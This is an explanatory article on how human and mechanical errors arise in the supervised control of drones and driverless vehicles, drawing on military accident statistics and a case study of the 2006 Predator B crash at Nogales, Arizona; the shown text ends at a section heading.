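# Human and mechanical error in the supervised control of unmanned vehicles

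## How people control unmanned vehicles, and where errors enter

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, car, boat or submersible with no pilot or driver aboard. People still control or supervise most of them. Someone may fly a drone with a joystick, mark a search area for it on a map, or wait at a desk to help a driverless taxi when a street is blocked. Engineers call this man-in-the-loop (or human-in-the-loop) control, which means that a person must act, approve or stand ready to intervene. That person is the operator, whatever their job title.

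An operator controls an unmanned vehicle through a loop. Sensors take measurements, and an onboard computer uses them to estimate the vehicle's position and surroundings. A data link carries the estimate to a display. The operator reads the display, decides what to do and enters a command, which travels back over the link to the actuators (the motors, brakes, control surfaces and engine that move the vehicle). The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats.

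### One turn of the control cycle

An error can start at any point in this cycle, and military drones have had errors at every one. In November 2000, a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter of the US Navy, hovered at 500 feet while its radar altimeter read 2 feet, because ground handlers had damaged its antennas. When commanded to land, it descended two feet. The onboard program registered a touchdown and, as designed, shut off the engine, and the helicopter crashed. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, includes the crash among its examples of human error. A second, independent height measurement or a person watching the helicopter could have exposed the false reading.

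The onboard computer has to choose which measurements to use. In June 2017, a navigation unit on a Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, began to indicate a left roll that had not happened. The computer used this false reading and rolled the aircraft right to compensate. Within six seconds the Global Hawk was close to upside down, and about half a minute later it broke up over California, according to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*. The other navigation units were working normally, so comparing the units' readings on board was the best chance of catching the fault, since the crew, in a ground shelter many miles away, had only seconds to react.

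Information can degrade or go missing before it reaches the operator. Williams cites a finding that symbols on the display of the Predator, an Air Force drone, became hard to see when the link was weak. Operators can notice that symbols are hard to see, but they get no such cue when a display omits information. On a Hunter, an Army drone, a ground crew member had switched off the autopilot. Nothing on the flight crew's displays showed the autopilot's status, so only the ground crew member was in a position to tell them. The operator, who normally flew with the autopilot on, did not notice the change, and this contributed to an accident.

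Operators also miss information that is on the display. Before a test flight of an MQ-9, the Predator's larger successor, the operator and the crew chief both missed a wrong reading for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the gauge read between 6.5 and 7.0 degrees when it should have read −1.0. The warnings began only during the takeoff run, after the drone had reached the speed at which it should lift its nose.

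A correct command can reach the wrong aircraft. After a bad landing, the crew of a Shadow, a small Army drone, commanded the damaged aircraft to stop its engine. Its broken antenna did not receive the command, which stayed pending in the ground software. When the same station took control of a second Shadow on its approach, the software sent the pending command to that aircraft, and it crashed. Williams classes the accident as both a procedural error and a display problem because the crew had skipped checklist items that could have revealed the pending command, and no display clearly showed its status.

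The uplink can deliver a command to the intended aircraft at the wrong time. *A Weak Link*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a Predator that drifted left on its takeoff run in April 2015. The link dropped while the operator was applying right rudder, and the aircraft began to take off on its own. The crew received an alert about the lost link, but one member was slow to carry out the procedure that keeps new commands from interfering in that situation. When the link briefly returned, the rudder command got through and the Predator veered off the right side of the runway.

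The actuators, which here include the engine, come last. In June 2018, a Global Hawk flying to the Middle East began to show fault codes for low oil because of a cracked line. The crew had 26 minutes' warning before the engine stopped. *Oil Leak, Improper Mission Planning Caused 2018 RQ-4 Crash*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that they had not properly planned airfields to divert to and that the aircraft crashed into the sea near Spain.

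### Three forms of control

How many errors an operator can catch depends on the job. In remote driving, a distant person steers, accelerates and brakes the vehicle directly. Many people call this teleoperation, but FAME's glossary entry *Remote driving* (2025) avoids the word because writers define it inconsistently. The operator often has to react to traffic within a second or so, and the link's delay (latency) uses up part of that time. If the operator does nothing, the vehicle keeps its last speed and steering until an onboard fallback, if it has one, stops it. The British standards body BSI (2023) defines a remote driver more broadly, including a person who watches the road from afar without touching the controls, ready to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention.

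In supervisory control, the machine handles moment-to-moment control while the operator sets goals, monitors and intervenes. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, reports experiments in a simulation where one operator supervises four vehicles by marking places to search on a map, and never sets an altitude or a heading. Operators can have almost nothing to do for hours, and then may have to respond to a fault within seconds. If the operator does nothing, the machine continues with its plan, including any error in it. Williams describes a Global Hawk that landed at an alternate airport and received the command to taxi. Unknown to the crew, a bug in the planning software had put a taxi speed of 155 knots into the mission plan. The aircraft accelerated until it could not make a turn, ran off the runway and collapsed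 its nose gear.

Remote assistance is narrower. BSI defines it as information or advice that a remote operator provides in response to an event, and excludes driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention. In the scheme that the industry group AVSC (2023) recommends, a car that meets a situation it can't handle should first bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", typically a stop in a reasonably safe place, and can then ask for help. The operator may approve a maneuver or clarify a confusing scene, but the driving system remains responsible for driving, according to a 2026 report on remote assistance from Senator Markey's office. In principle, safety does not depend on a fast reply. But without a reply the car stays where it is, which is harmless in a parking lot but dangerous on a railroad crossing.

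Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, name remote assistance and remote driving as the industry's common approaches to controlling driverless vehicles. A company can assign the two to different teams. At the robotaxi firm Waymo in February 2026, only a US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A single aircraft can also switch between forms of control. The Navy's Pioneer drone could follow preprogrammed waypoints, hold a speed, altitude and heading that the operator set with knobs, or be flown directly with a joystick. Each switch changed how quickly the operator had to respond and what would happen if he looked away.

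### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, sets out a finer scale with ten levels. At level 1 the person makes every decision and the computer at most carries it out. At level 5 the computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it. At level 10 it decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

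If the operator does nothing, an action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. An operator who has dozed off will therefore block a good action at level 5 and let a bad one through at level 6.

The levels describe one task at a time, and a vehicle usually has many, so a single level for the whole vehicle can hide tasks that still depend on the operator. The Shadow's automated system flew the approach and landing, normally without help from the operator. But the operator had to send the command to stop the engine after touchdown and, with no picture from the aircraft, relied on word from an observer outside.

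### Slips, mistakes and latent failures

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of human error by whether the action matched the intention. In a slip, the person means to do the right thing but does something else. For example, a Predator operator accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's internal memory in flight. Williams also relays a complaint that the key presses for the Predator's lights were almost the same as those for cutting its engine, which makes a slip more likely.

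In a mistake, the person does what he intended, but the intention is wrong. Air Combat Command, the Air Force command responsible for these drones, describes an operator who took over a Global Hawk on its approach and commanded an altitude override instead of a new route. The aircraft reached the start of its final approach about 4,000 feet too high. If he chose the override deliberately, that was a mistake. Training or a display showing where the override would lead might have helped, but a better-spaced keyboard would not have.

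Failures also differ in how soon they cause harm. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, defined active failures as errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, usually by people at the controls. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage lies dormant until something else sets it off. They tend to come from designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff. The erasure of the Predator's memory involved both. The operator's slip was an active failure, while the software that allowed such a command in flight, without protection, had been a latent failure since it was written. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, pictured a system's defenses as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens only when holes in many slices line up.

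Reason's early evidence came from nuclear power, where an industry body had traced 180 significant events in 1983 and 1984 to 387 root causes. By Reason's reading, at least 92 percent of the causes were man-made, but operators had initiated only about 8 percent. The second figure depends on how the causes were classified. It matches the share listed as failures to follow procedures and leaves out lack of knowledge or training, which another analyst might attribute partly to the operator. Reason also acknowledged that if people can identify latent failures only after an accident, the idea does little to prevent accidents, even though it explains a lot about them.

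### Missed alarms and false alarms

Many of these errors would do no harm if a detector caught them in time. But a detector can fail to warn of a real problem (a missed alarm, or miss), as when the Global Hawk failed to reject its bad roll data in 2017, or it can warn when nothing is wrong (a false alarm).

Tuning a detector to reduce one usually raises the other. Suppose a program compares two roll sensors and sounds an alarm when they disagree by more than a set amount, the threshold. Healthy sensors never agree perfectly. Say they differ by 2 degrees on average, and by 4 degrees when one is faulty, and that in both conditions the difference scatters around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree. (The numbers are invented.) The two curves overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly:

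| Alarm threshold | False alarms, per healthy check | Misses, per faulty check |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 degrees | 31% | 7% |
| 3.0 degrees | 16% | 16% |
| 3.5 degrees | 7% | 31% |

Moving the threshold reduces the errors in one column but increases those in the other. Reducing both requires better information, such as from a more precise sensor, a third sensor to break ties, or a longer look before deciding. A rolling aircraft may not have time for the longer look.

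This is worse for the operator when real faults are rare. If one check in a thousand involves a real fault, the middle setting produces roughly 190 false alarms for every true one. An operator who learns to ignore that alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will probably ignore a true alarm too.

### Bainbridge's argument

Automating whatever can be automated and keeping a person for the rest leaves that person with a bad job, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from cockpits. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

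Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent long enough monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a sudden alarm leaves no time for this. A takeover also usually means that something unusual has gone wrong, so it requires more skill than normal work.

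Monitoring is no easier, because people cannot watch a display effectively for long when little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. It is also odd to ask a person to check a computer's decisions in real time when the computer is used because it decides faster and considers more factors than a person can.

She recommended that operators take hands-on control for part of every shift, or practice in a simulator where that is impossible, and that systems shut down automatically wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Since nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Automatic shutdown suits robotaxis, which can often stop and ask for help, better than aircraft in flight, which have to keep flying while someone works out the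 problem.

The paper is a short argument based on other people's studies and contains no drone data, but its argument fits the Global Hawk of the early 2000s well. The aircraft's flights were preprogrammed from takeoff to landing, and the crew's basic task was to monitor the aircraft and run its cameras and other payload. Williams cites an analysis suggesting that operators did not follow the automated mission software closely and so became less able to handle faults. The status reports they had to watch were in hexadecimal code and did not show trends.

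*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes the field that grew up around such arguments. It argues that specialists treat variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. Accident files give a lopsided picture of this variation because successful rescues are rarely recorded. Williams mentions one that nearly went unrecorded. During a Coast Guard test, control of an Altair drone passed to a station where a fuel switch was in the wrong position, and the engine stopped. The aircraft was high enough for a restart, and the flight continued without incident.

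### "Human" and "mechanical" as labels

Most of the accidents above are hard to classify as either human or mechanical. People on the ground, through carelessness or bad luck, caused the sensor fault that gave the Fire Scout a false height reading, and the fault led to a crash because a designer had allowed that reading to shut off an engine. Cost-cutting can also combine human and mechanical causes. Williams reports that savings on military drones, such as wooden propellers and less attention to watertight sealing, left some of them more vulnerable to rain than manned aircraft. When water gets into the electronics, the failure is electrical, but it results from a decision someone made about the seals years earlier.

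The 2017 Global Hawk loss shows how poorly a label of human or mechanical error can describe an accident. Investigators found no evidence that human factors contributed, but they also found that switching off two of the four navigation units after takeoff had contributed substantially. If all four had been on and equally healthy, the computer would have taken its data from one of the two that were switched off. The crew made no error, since they were following the standard procedure, but people had written that procedure. The mechanical cause is also unclear, because tests never established why the faulty unit failed.

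Any count of accidents by human and mechanical cause depends on how far the investigators chose to trace the causes. An investigator who stops at a broken part records a mechanical cause, even though asking why the part could do so much harm would nearly always lead to a person.

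## What accident records say about human and mechanical causes

In the early 2000s, four teams counted the causes of US military drone accidents. They studied much the same aircraft and some of the same accidents, but their figures for the share of accidents with human causes ranged from 17 to 68 percent.

The 17 percent comes from a reliability study that the Office of the Secretary of Defense released in 2003. The Department of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002) includes an extract covering the Predator, Pioneer and Hunter, which had flown a combined total of nearly 100,000 hours by late 2002. Analysts attributed 37 percent of their accidents primarily to power and propulsion, 26 percent to flight control, 17 percent to "human/ground" causes, 11 percent to communications and 9 percent to everything else. Israeli losses had a similar mechanical profile, with 32 percent attributed to propulsion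 and 28 percent to flight control, according to Norris, who reported on the study for Flight International.

Two years later, an Air Force team that included Maj. Anthony Tvaryanas reassessed 221 mishaps and found human factors in 133 of them, or 60.2 percent, Aviation Today reported. The mishaps occurred from 1994 to 2003 across the Air Force, Army, Navy and Marine Corps, and each caused more than $20,000 in damage.

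The other two teams found rates in between, at least on average. Manning, Rash and colleagues (2004), in *The Role of Human Causal Factors in U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents*, reviewed the 56 drone accidents in the Army's database from January 1995 to February 2003 and found human error in 18, or 32 percent. Williams analyzed each aircraft type separately and found human factors in 21 percent of Shadow accidents and 67 percent of Predator accidents (68 in his abstract), with the Pioneer and Hunter between them.

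### Ten accidents, five ways to count

Part of the disagreement comes from how causes are counted. In four of ten hypothetical accidents, a part failed and the crew could do nothing about it. In two, the aircraft was working properly and the crew made one error. In the other four, a part failed and the crew then made two errors in dealing with it.

| Counting rule | Human | Mechanical |
|---|---|---|
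| Primary cause, meaning the first thing to go wrong | 20% | 80% |
| Primary cause, meaning the last chance to save the aircraft | 60% | 40% |
| Sole cause | 20% | 40% |
| Any contributing cause | 60% | 80% |
| Share of all causal factors | 56% | 44% |

Every row describes the same ten accidents. The "any contributing cause" row adds up to more than 100 percent because it counts the four mixed accidents as both human and mechanical. The "sole cause" row adds up to less than 100 percent because it doesn't count those four in either category. The last row counts errors and broken parts instead of accidents, so a crew that makes two errors counts twice as much as a crew that makes one.

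Accidents with both human and mechanical causes are common in the records. Manning and colleagues describe a Predator lost in Bosnia in April 1999 after it iced up and its engine lost power. Its pilots became too absorbed in the unusual weather, communicated poorly with each other and lost control. An analyst who can record only one cause has to choose among the weather, the engine and the crew.

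The Defense Department's 17 percent counts only mishaps in which human error was the primary cause, while the Air Force's 60.2 percent counts any mishap to which human factors contributed. The two samples overlap only partly, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the counting rule alone. Manning and colleagues list every combination of causes for the Army's 56 accidents, which gives some idea of the rule's effect. Human error was the sole cause of 6 accidents (11 percent) and a cause, alone or with others, of 18 (32 percent).

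Another 17 accidents had no determined cause, and some of those reports had stayed incomplete for years. Leaving them out raises the human share to 18 of 39, or 46 percent. If a person contributed to all 17, the share would be 35 of 56, or 63 percent. A reader could therefore get figures from 11 to 63 percent from the same small database, depending on how the accidents are counted.

### HFACS and its four levels

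Analysts also differ in how far beyond the person at the controls they look for a human cause. Both the Army and the Air Force teams used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for aviation. It divides Reason's active and latent failures into categories on four levels, with 17 categories in the Army team's version.

The lowest level, unsafe acts, covers active failures. These include skill-based errors (leaving out a checklist item), decision errors (misdiagnosing an emergency) and perceptual errors (misjudging a position because of a visual illusion). They also include violations, which are deliberate, such as knowingly exceeding the limits of a mission. The second level, preconditions for unsafe acts, covers people's condition and how they worked together, including fatigue, complacency and poor crew coordination.

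The upper two levels concern people who may not have been near the aircraft. Unsafe supervision includes failing to provide training, planning a mission that leaves the crew too little rest, and letting a known problem continue. Organizational influences include money, staffing, equipment design, time pressure and the unit's culture.

When Manning and colleagues coded their 18 human-error accidents, they found unsafe acts in 11, unsafe supervision in 9, organizational influences in 8 and preconditions in only 1. One of the unsafe acts was a decision to command idle power after the aircraft's hook had caught the arresting cable. They coded no unsafe act in seven of the 18 accidents, so "human error" in this study does not always mean operator error.

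The single precondition probably reflects how the reports were filled out more than the state of the crews. Only 35 of the 56 reports had a usable entry for the operator's hours on duty, and only 33 had one for hours of sleep. Eleven gave zero for both. An analyst has little chance of detecting fatigue from such reports.

The two teams also seem to have applied HFACS at different stages. Manning and colleagues used it on the 18 accidents in which the Army's investigators had already identified human error, so they could classify those accidents but could hardly add to their number. The Air Force team used it to reassess all 221 mishaps, and could find human factors that the original investigators had not considered.

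The 2003 study's primary-cause count treats a failed propulsion part as mechanical. An HFACS coder who reads the top level, organizational influences, broadly could trace the same failure to cost-cutting and count it as a human cause.

Two coders may disagree on such a case. Manning and colleagues acknowledged that their own assignments were somewhat subjective. Oncu and Yildiz (2014) reached the same view in *An analysis of human causal factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) accidents*, after finding that 65 percent of 287 causal factors in 68 accidents were human. They counted factors, as in the last row of the invented example, and found more than four per accident, so their 65 percent doesn't measure the same thing as the Air Force's 60.2 percent.

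### Why the aircraft differ

Williams reasonably kept his data separate because operators controlled each type of drone differently. His samples also differ greatly in size. An accident can count under both human and mechanical causes, and he put maintenance errors in a separate category.

| Aircraft | Accidents | Human factors | Aircraft failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 24 | 21% | 67% |
| Pioneer | 239 | 28% | 65% |
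| Hunter | 32 | 47% | 50% |
| Predator | 12 | 67% | 42% |

Mechanical and electrical failure caused more accidents than human error for every type here except the Predator. If the types were pooled, human error would account for 31 percent of accidents, but nearly four-fifths of the pooled accidents involved the Pioneer.

Much of the difference between the first three comes from landing. The Pioneer and Hunter needed an external pilot, who watched the aircraft directly and flew it with a controller like a hobbyist's. When the aircraft flew toward the pilot, left and right on the controller were reversed from the pilot's point of view. Landing errors accounted for 46 of the Pioneer's 68 human-factors accidents and 7 of the Hunter's 15.

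The Shadow had no external pilot. It took off from a launcher and landed automatically. Only 5 of its 24 accidents involved human factors, but the automatic landing system failed in 6, which Williams counted as aircraft failures. Automation had shifted landing accidents from the human category to the aircraft category. These figures don't show whether it also made them rarer, because they leave out how many landings each aircraft made.

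The Predator's high share of accidents with human causes is based on only 12 accidents, so reclassifying one would change it by about 8 percentage points. All 12 were Class A mishaps, the most serious kind, which at the time meant a destroyed aircraft, at least $1 million in damage, or a death or permanent total disability. Williams could not get the Air Force's records of less serious mishaps. In a larger Predator sample that included minor incidents, the share with human causes was lower, about half.

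### Recurrent pathways to error

That larger sample comes from Tvaryanas and Thompson's *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (2008). Of all 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents reported to the Air Force Safety Center for fiscal years 1997 to 2005, they analyzed the 48 that involved crew members. They wanted to know whether particular latent failures tended to lead to particular errors at the controls.

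Tvaryanas and Thompson mainly used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of variables that tend to vary together. Here, each group consisted of HFACS categories that tended to appear in the same accidents. Four groups each combined one type of unsafe act with one or more types of latent failure, and Tvaryanas and Thompson treated these as pathways from latent failure to accident. Two other groups contained only latent failures, related to fatigue and motivation. The researchers then drew a tree diagram to measure how strong the links were.

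Two of the four pathways accounted for 57 percent of the crew-related mishaps, and both were consistent with a failure to perceive the environment. Human-factors researchers treat perception as the first step of situation awareness, followed by understanding what is there and projecting what will happen next. Predator operators flew using a forward camera with a 30-degree field of view, without the engine noise, motion and peripheral vision that pilots on board use.

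The 57 percent applies only to the 48 crew-related cases and amounts to less than 30 percent of all 95. In the tree diagram, most of the mishaps trace back to latent failures in the organization and in the technology the crews worked with, so the figure does not mean that inattentive operators caused these accidents. This pattern points toward redesigning the control station before retraining the crews.

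The pathways are better evidence of association than of cause. Forty-eight accidents is a small sample for this method, and categories would also group together if coders habitually ticked them together. The Air Force's 2005 study offers some separate support for looking at the equipment. It linked 15 Predator mishaps to the interface between operator and computer, and found that experienced military pilots made as many judgment errors as enlisted operators with no earlier flight training. This suggests that selecting more experienced pilots is unlikely to reduce those errors.

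### Whether the balance has changed

In the Army, mechanical failure remained a larger cause of accidents than human error. *Review of U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accident Reports* (Feltman, Curry and Kelley, 2018) examined 288 accidents from October 2010 to September 2015. Investigators had attributed 69 of them, or 24 percent, to human error. That is below the 32 percent for 1995–2003, even though the 69 include maintenance mistakes. The Shadow in particular had many failures of its engine and control electronics.

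Many of the human errors were basic. Thirteen accidents, ten of them in Afghanistan, involved poor planning and a weak grasp of where the aircraft was, and often ended with a drone flying into terrain. Seven involved fueling and ten involved maintenance. On four flights, someone had left the cover on the pitot probe, which measures airspeed. Feltman and colleagues suggested adding terrain and fuel warnings to the software and having a second person check the work. They also found that the reports had too little detail to show what the operators had been doing or whether shift changes had tired them.

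The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* reports that mishap rates for the Shadow and the larger Gray Eagle rose in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, and that materiel failures still caused most mishaps. Graham Wild, Glenn Baxter and John Murray studied more than 150 reported civil incidents from 2006 to 2016 and attributed 64 percent to technical problems, according to Space War's *Tech issues cause most drone accidents* (2016).

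Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a talk by the research psychologist Robert Nullmeyer, who said that equipment had been the primary factor in Predator mishaps from 1997 to 2006 but that people had caused 83 percent of more recent ones. The human causes he named were gaps in skill and knowledge, fixation on one thing, and poor crew coordination.

The human share can rise like this without anyone making more errors. If better parts prevented three of the four purely mechanical accidents in the invented example, people would have contributed to six of the remaining seven, and the human share would rise from 60 to 86 percent. Feltman and colleagues expected the Army's human share to rise for this reason as its drones matured. Fewer mechanical accidents probably don't fully explain the Predator's rise, because its overall mishap rate was also increasing, which Nullmeyer attributed mostly to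 human error.

The most recent of these figures covers fiscal year 2021, so the balance between human and mechanical causes may be different for the drones flying in 2025 and 2026. Even within one program, an average can go out of date quickly. The Hunter's Class A mishap rate fell from 255 per 100,000 flight hours before 1996 to 16 afterward, and Williams's figure of 47 percent mixes accidents from both periods.

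### Flight hours, near misses and rescues

The percentage of accidents attributed to human error measures only its share of accidents. Estimating how often people err also requires knowing how many chances they had to err, and flight hours are the usual substitute for that number. This can reverse a comparison between two aircraft, since the one with the larger share of accidents attributed to human error can have fewer such accidents per flight hour.

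The Department of Defense gives Class A mishap rates of 334 per 100,000 hours for the Pioneer and 32 for the Predator. Multiplying these rates by Williams's shares gives about 94 accidents with a human contribution per 100,000 hours on the Pioneer and 21 on the Predator. The estimate is rough because his Pioneer share covers mishaps of every severity. Still, human error was probably a worse problem on the Pioneer, even though it contributed to a much smaller share of that drone's accidents.

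Crewed aircraft show the same effect more strongly. Human error plays a part in a high share of their accidents largely because the machines seldom fail. Williams cites estimates of 70 to 80 percent, higher than nearly any of the drone counts. But the F-16 fighter had only 3.5 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours in the year that the Defense Department chose for comparison. Even at 80 percent, fewer than three mishaps per 100,000 hours would involve human error.

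Raw counts are also misleading because they don't account for how much each aircraft flew. Of the 69 human-error accidents that Feltman and colleagues found, 50 involved the Shadow and only 7 the Hunter, but the Hunter's rate per 10,000 flight hours was slightly higher, at 1.28 against 1.19. Flight hours are still a crude measure for operators who may do little for most of a flight and then have to land the aircraft. For the external pilots, errors per landing would be more informative.

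These records omit most near misses because the military classifies accidents by cost and injury. The damage threshold in the Air Force's 2005 study was $20,000. A drone that clears a ridge by ten feet causes no damage, although the operator's error may be the same as in a crash. The price of the aircraft also affects what counts as serious. Under the Army's 2015 rules, a destroyed drone was a Class A accident only if replacing it cost at least $2 million, and a Shadow cost about $325,000 in 2003. The military counts also exclude civilian agencies' drones, such as the Predator B that crashed at Nogales in 2006.

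Errors and faults that an operator caught in time are the hardest to find in accident records. Suppose that engines falter on 100 flights. Crews land 90 of the aircraft safely, lose 5 through mishandling, and lose 5 that nobody could have saved. The accident records will include the 10 crashes, half of them involving human error, but not the 90 flights that landed safely.

The Defense Department's roadmap noted that human error was blamed for 70 percent of non-combat aircraft losses. It argued that unmanned aircraft could eventually bring such losses close to zero, because programmers can correct the software after each accident. But removing human error would not necessarily reduce crashes. If engines failed on 100 aircraft and human pilots could save 90, software that never mishandled an engine failure but could save only 80 would remove human error from the accident records while doubling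 the number of crashes from 10 to 20.

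## The Predator B crash at Nogales, 2006: switching consoles

Early on April 25, 2006, a Predator B drone patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) lost engine power and crashed near Nogales, Arizona. It came down within 100 yards of a house but injured no one. According to Werfelman's *Reining in the UAS* (2007), this was the first crash of an unmanned aircraft that the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had investigated.

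A screen froze first, and the engine later stopped because a lever was in the wrong position. Whether the crash is classified as mechanical or human error therefore depends on whether the classification uses the first failure or the direct cause of the engine stopping.

### Two consoles and one lever

General Atomics, which built the aircraft, also flew and maintained it for CBP under contract. Its crew worked in a ground control station at an Army airfield in Sierra Vista, Arizona. The station had two nearly identical consoles side by side. The operator, whom the investigators called the pilot, normally flew from the left console, while a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the right one. Either console could control the aircraft, so the right one was also the backup.

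Each console had a "condition lever", and what it did depended on the console's current job. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives both sets of functions:

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console running the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve, so the engine can run | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
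| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

The lever on the camera console was usually in the middle position, which was correct for filming. If flight control was switched to that console with the lever still in the middle, the lever would command the engine to stop.

This is a mode error, an action that would be right in one state of the system but is wrong in its current state. It is unusual because nobody moved a lever to the wrong position. The lever was set correctly for the camera, and the operator switched the console from filming to flying without moving it. He knew he was changing the console's mode but overlooked that this would change what the lever controlled.

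The pilot's experience probably made this easier to overlook. He had flown the older Predator A for 519 hours and the Predator B for only 27. The Predator A's consoles had no condition lever to match, so he could switch between them without risk of stopping the engine this way.

### The night of the crash

The flight was due to leave at 5 p.m., but the left console could not connect to the aircraft. A technician restarted the equipment without success, then phoned General Atomics in California. The people he spoke to had never seen the problem, but they advised him to swap the main processor cards of the two consoles. After he did, both consoles connected, and the aircraft took off at 6:51 p.m.

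The operators took turns at the controls. The one on duty at the time of the crash had flown from 7 to 9 p.m. and took over again at 3 a.m. Some time later, the lower screen on the left console went blank. When the picture came back, the data had frozen. The operator told the Border Patrol agent that he needed the right console, and the agent left the station.

The operator said he then checked that the right console had the ignition set to "hot" and the stability system on, the first two items on the checklist for switching consoles. He did not do the third, which is to set the lever that stops the engine to the same position on both consoles. He told investigators that he had been in a hurry and had not used the checklist.

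Recorded data show that control passed to the right console at 3:32:57. One second later the lever registered in the stop position, and at 3:33:01 an engine-out warning appeared on one of the displays. At 3:35:03 the station lost all data from the aircraft. The crew therefore had about two minutes to realize that the engine had stopped and push the lever forward.

The control station made it hard to notice that the engine had stopped. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, explains that the right console's main display did not normally show engine data, because a camera operator doesn't need them. The engine-out warning appeared on a lower display, among other highlighted warnings that were not ordered by urgency. The same tone sounded for every kind of fault. The technician on duty heard it and thought that the aircraft had lost its satellite link. He may well have been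 right, but the underlying problem was the stopped engine, which led the aircraft to shut down its satellite equipment to save battery power.

The operator could see that the aircraft was losing altitude but did not know why. The technician recalled him saying that the right console had locked up too. NTSB investigators later found that the right console was working, and concluded that the operator should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

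The crew then switched off the ground transmitter, which would have made sense if both consoles had locked up. This was meant to trigger the lost-link procedure, in which the aircraft climbs by itself and follows a preset route until someone can reconnect. The operator and the technician each described this as his own idea. But with its engine off, the aircraft could only glide, and it soon sank too low for the station's line-of-sight radio to reach it. The operator had phoned his instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp. The instructor arrived shortly after the transmitter went off, looked at the console and said that the controls were in the wrong positions. By then nobody could reconnect, and the aircraft hit a rocky slope at about 3:50.

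The Predator B had two backups that might have helped: a satellite link for limited control and a system that could reignite the engine automatically. When the engine stopped, the aircraft went onto battery power and turned off the satellite link. The automatic ignition worked only when the satellite system was on, so it was unavailable when it was needed. This was a common-cause failure, in which one condition, here the stopped engine, defeats several supposedly separate safeguards.

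The battery-saving program also cut power to the transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and altitude to air traffic control. The controller blocked the airspace from 15,000 feet down to the ground and asked the operator where the aircraft was, but the operator did not know.

### Mechanical, human and organizational links

The mechanical failure that contributed to the crash was a console lockup, which nobody has explained. A log in the station listed 16 lockups across both consoles since mid-December 2005, but not their causes. Nine occurred in the three months before the crash, including two before takeoff on the accident flight. Investigators tried to reproduce the fault in May 2006 but could not. They found no anomalies in the engine, so it had stopped only because it had no fuel.

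A frozen console endangered the aircraft only indirectly, because the crew had to switch to the working one. If an operator in a hurry forgot the lever once in every 20 switches (an invented rate), the chance of forgetting it at least once in 16 switches would be 56 percent. Not every lockup in the log led to a switch in flight, but each one that did created another risk of stopping the engine by accident.

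CBP and General Atomics had come to accept lockups as routine and cleared them by turning the power off and on. NTSB investigators also objected to launching the aircraft after only a card swap, because the swap could move an unsolved problem to the backup console.

Human error in the crash went beyond the operator's omission. The checklist required pilots in both seats, ready to switch back. With only one pilot on duty, the technician should have taken the second seat and helped with the checklist, where he could have read out the third item. He advised the operator to switch consoles, but he had been busy at a workstation in the rear, recording what was running on the frozen console to document the fault.

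The instructor should have been in the station all along, because the operator had not completed his training and CBP had agreed verbally that he could fly only with an instructor physically present. The training events he had missed included the procedures for handovers on the ground and in the air. His records listed no specific training in switching between consoles, and there was no Predator B simulator to practice in. Ten days after the crash, the Air Force representative who reviewed operators' training refused to approve him.

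These human causes are difficult to separate from the organizational ones. The CBP employee who gave the verbal approval was still in training for the job of approving operators, and verbal approval was not the agency's standard practice. CBP's staff lacked the engineering and maintenance expertise to judge its contractor's work. The agency could not certify that the aircraft was airworthy, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had temporarily waived that requirement, partly for national security reasons. NTSB officials acknowledged that CBP had been under orders to start flying within a very short time.

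The role of the spare parts shortage is less clear. The NTSB did not consider it a factor in the accident. But Werfelman reports that the technician who prepared the aircraft said he had swapped the cards, instead of replacing the suspect one, because CBP had bought very few spares. Nobody can say whether a new card would have prevented the lockup, because the cause of the lockups is unknown.

General Atomics also had an earlier warning. In July 2004, 21 months before the Nogales crash, the engine of its Altair drone, an aircraft very similar to the Predator B, stopped after a change of stations in the Coast Guard test. At the time of the crash, the consoles at Sierra Vista could still shut off an engine in much the same way.

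### The NTSB's verdict and the MIT re-analysis
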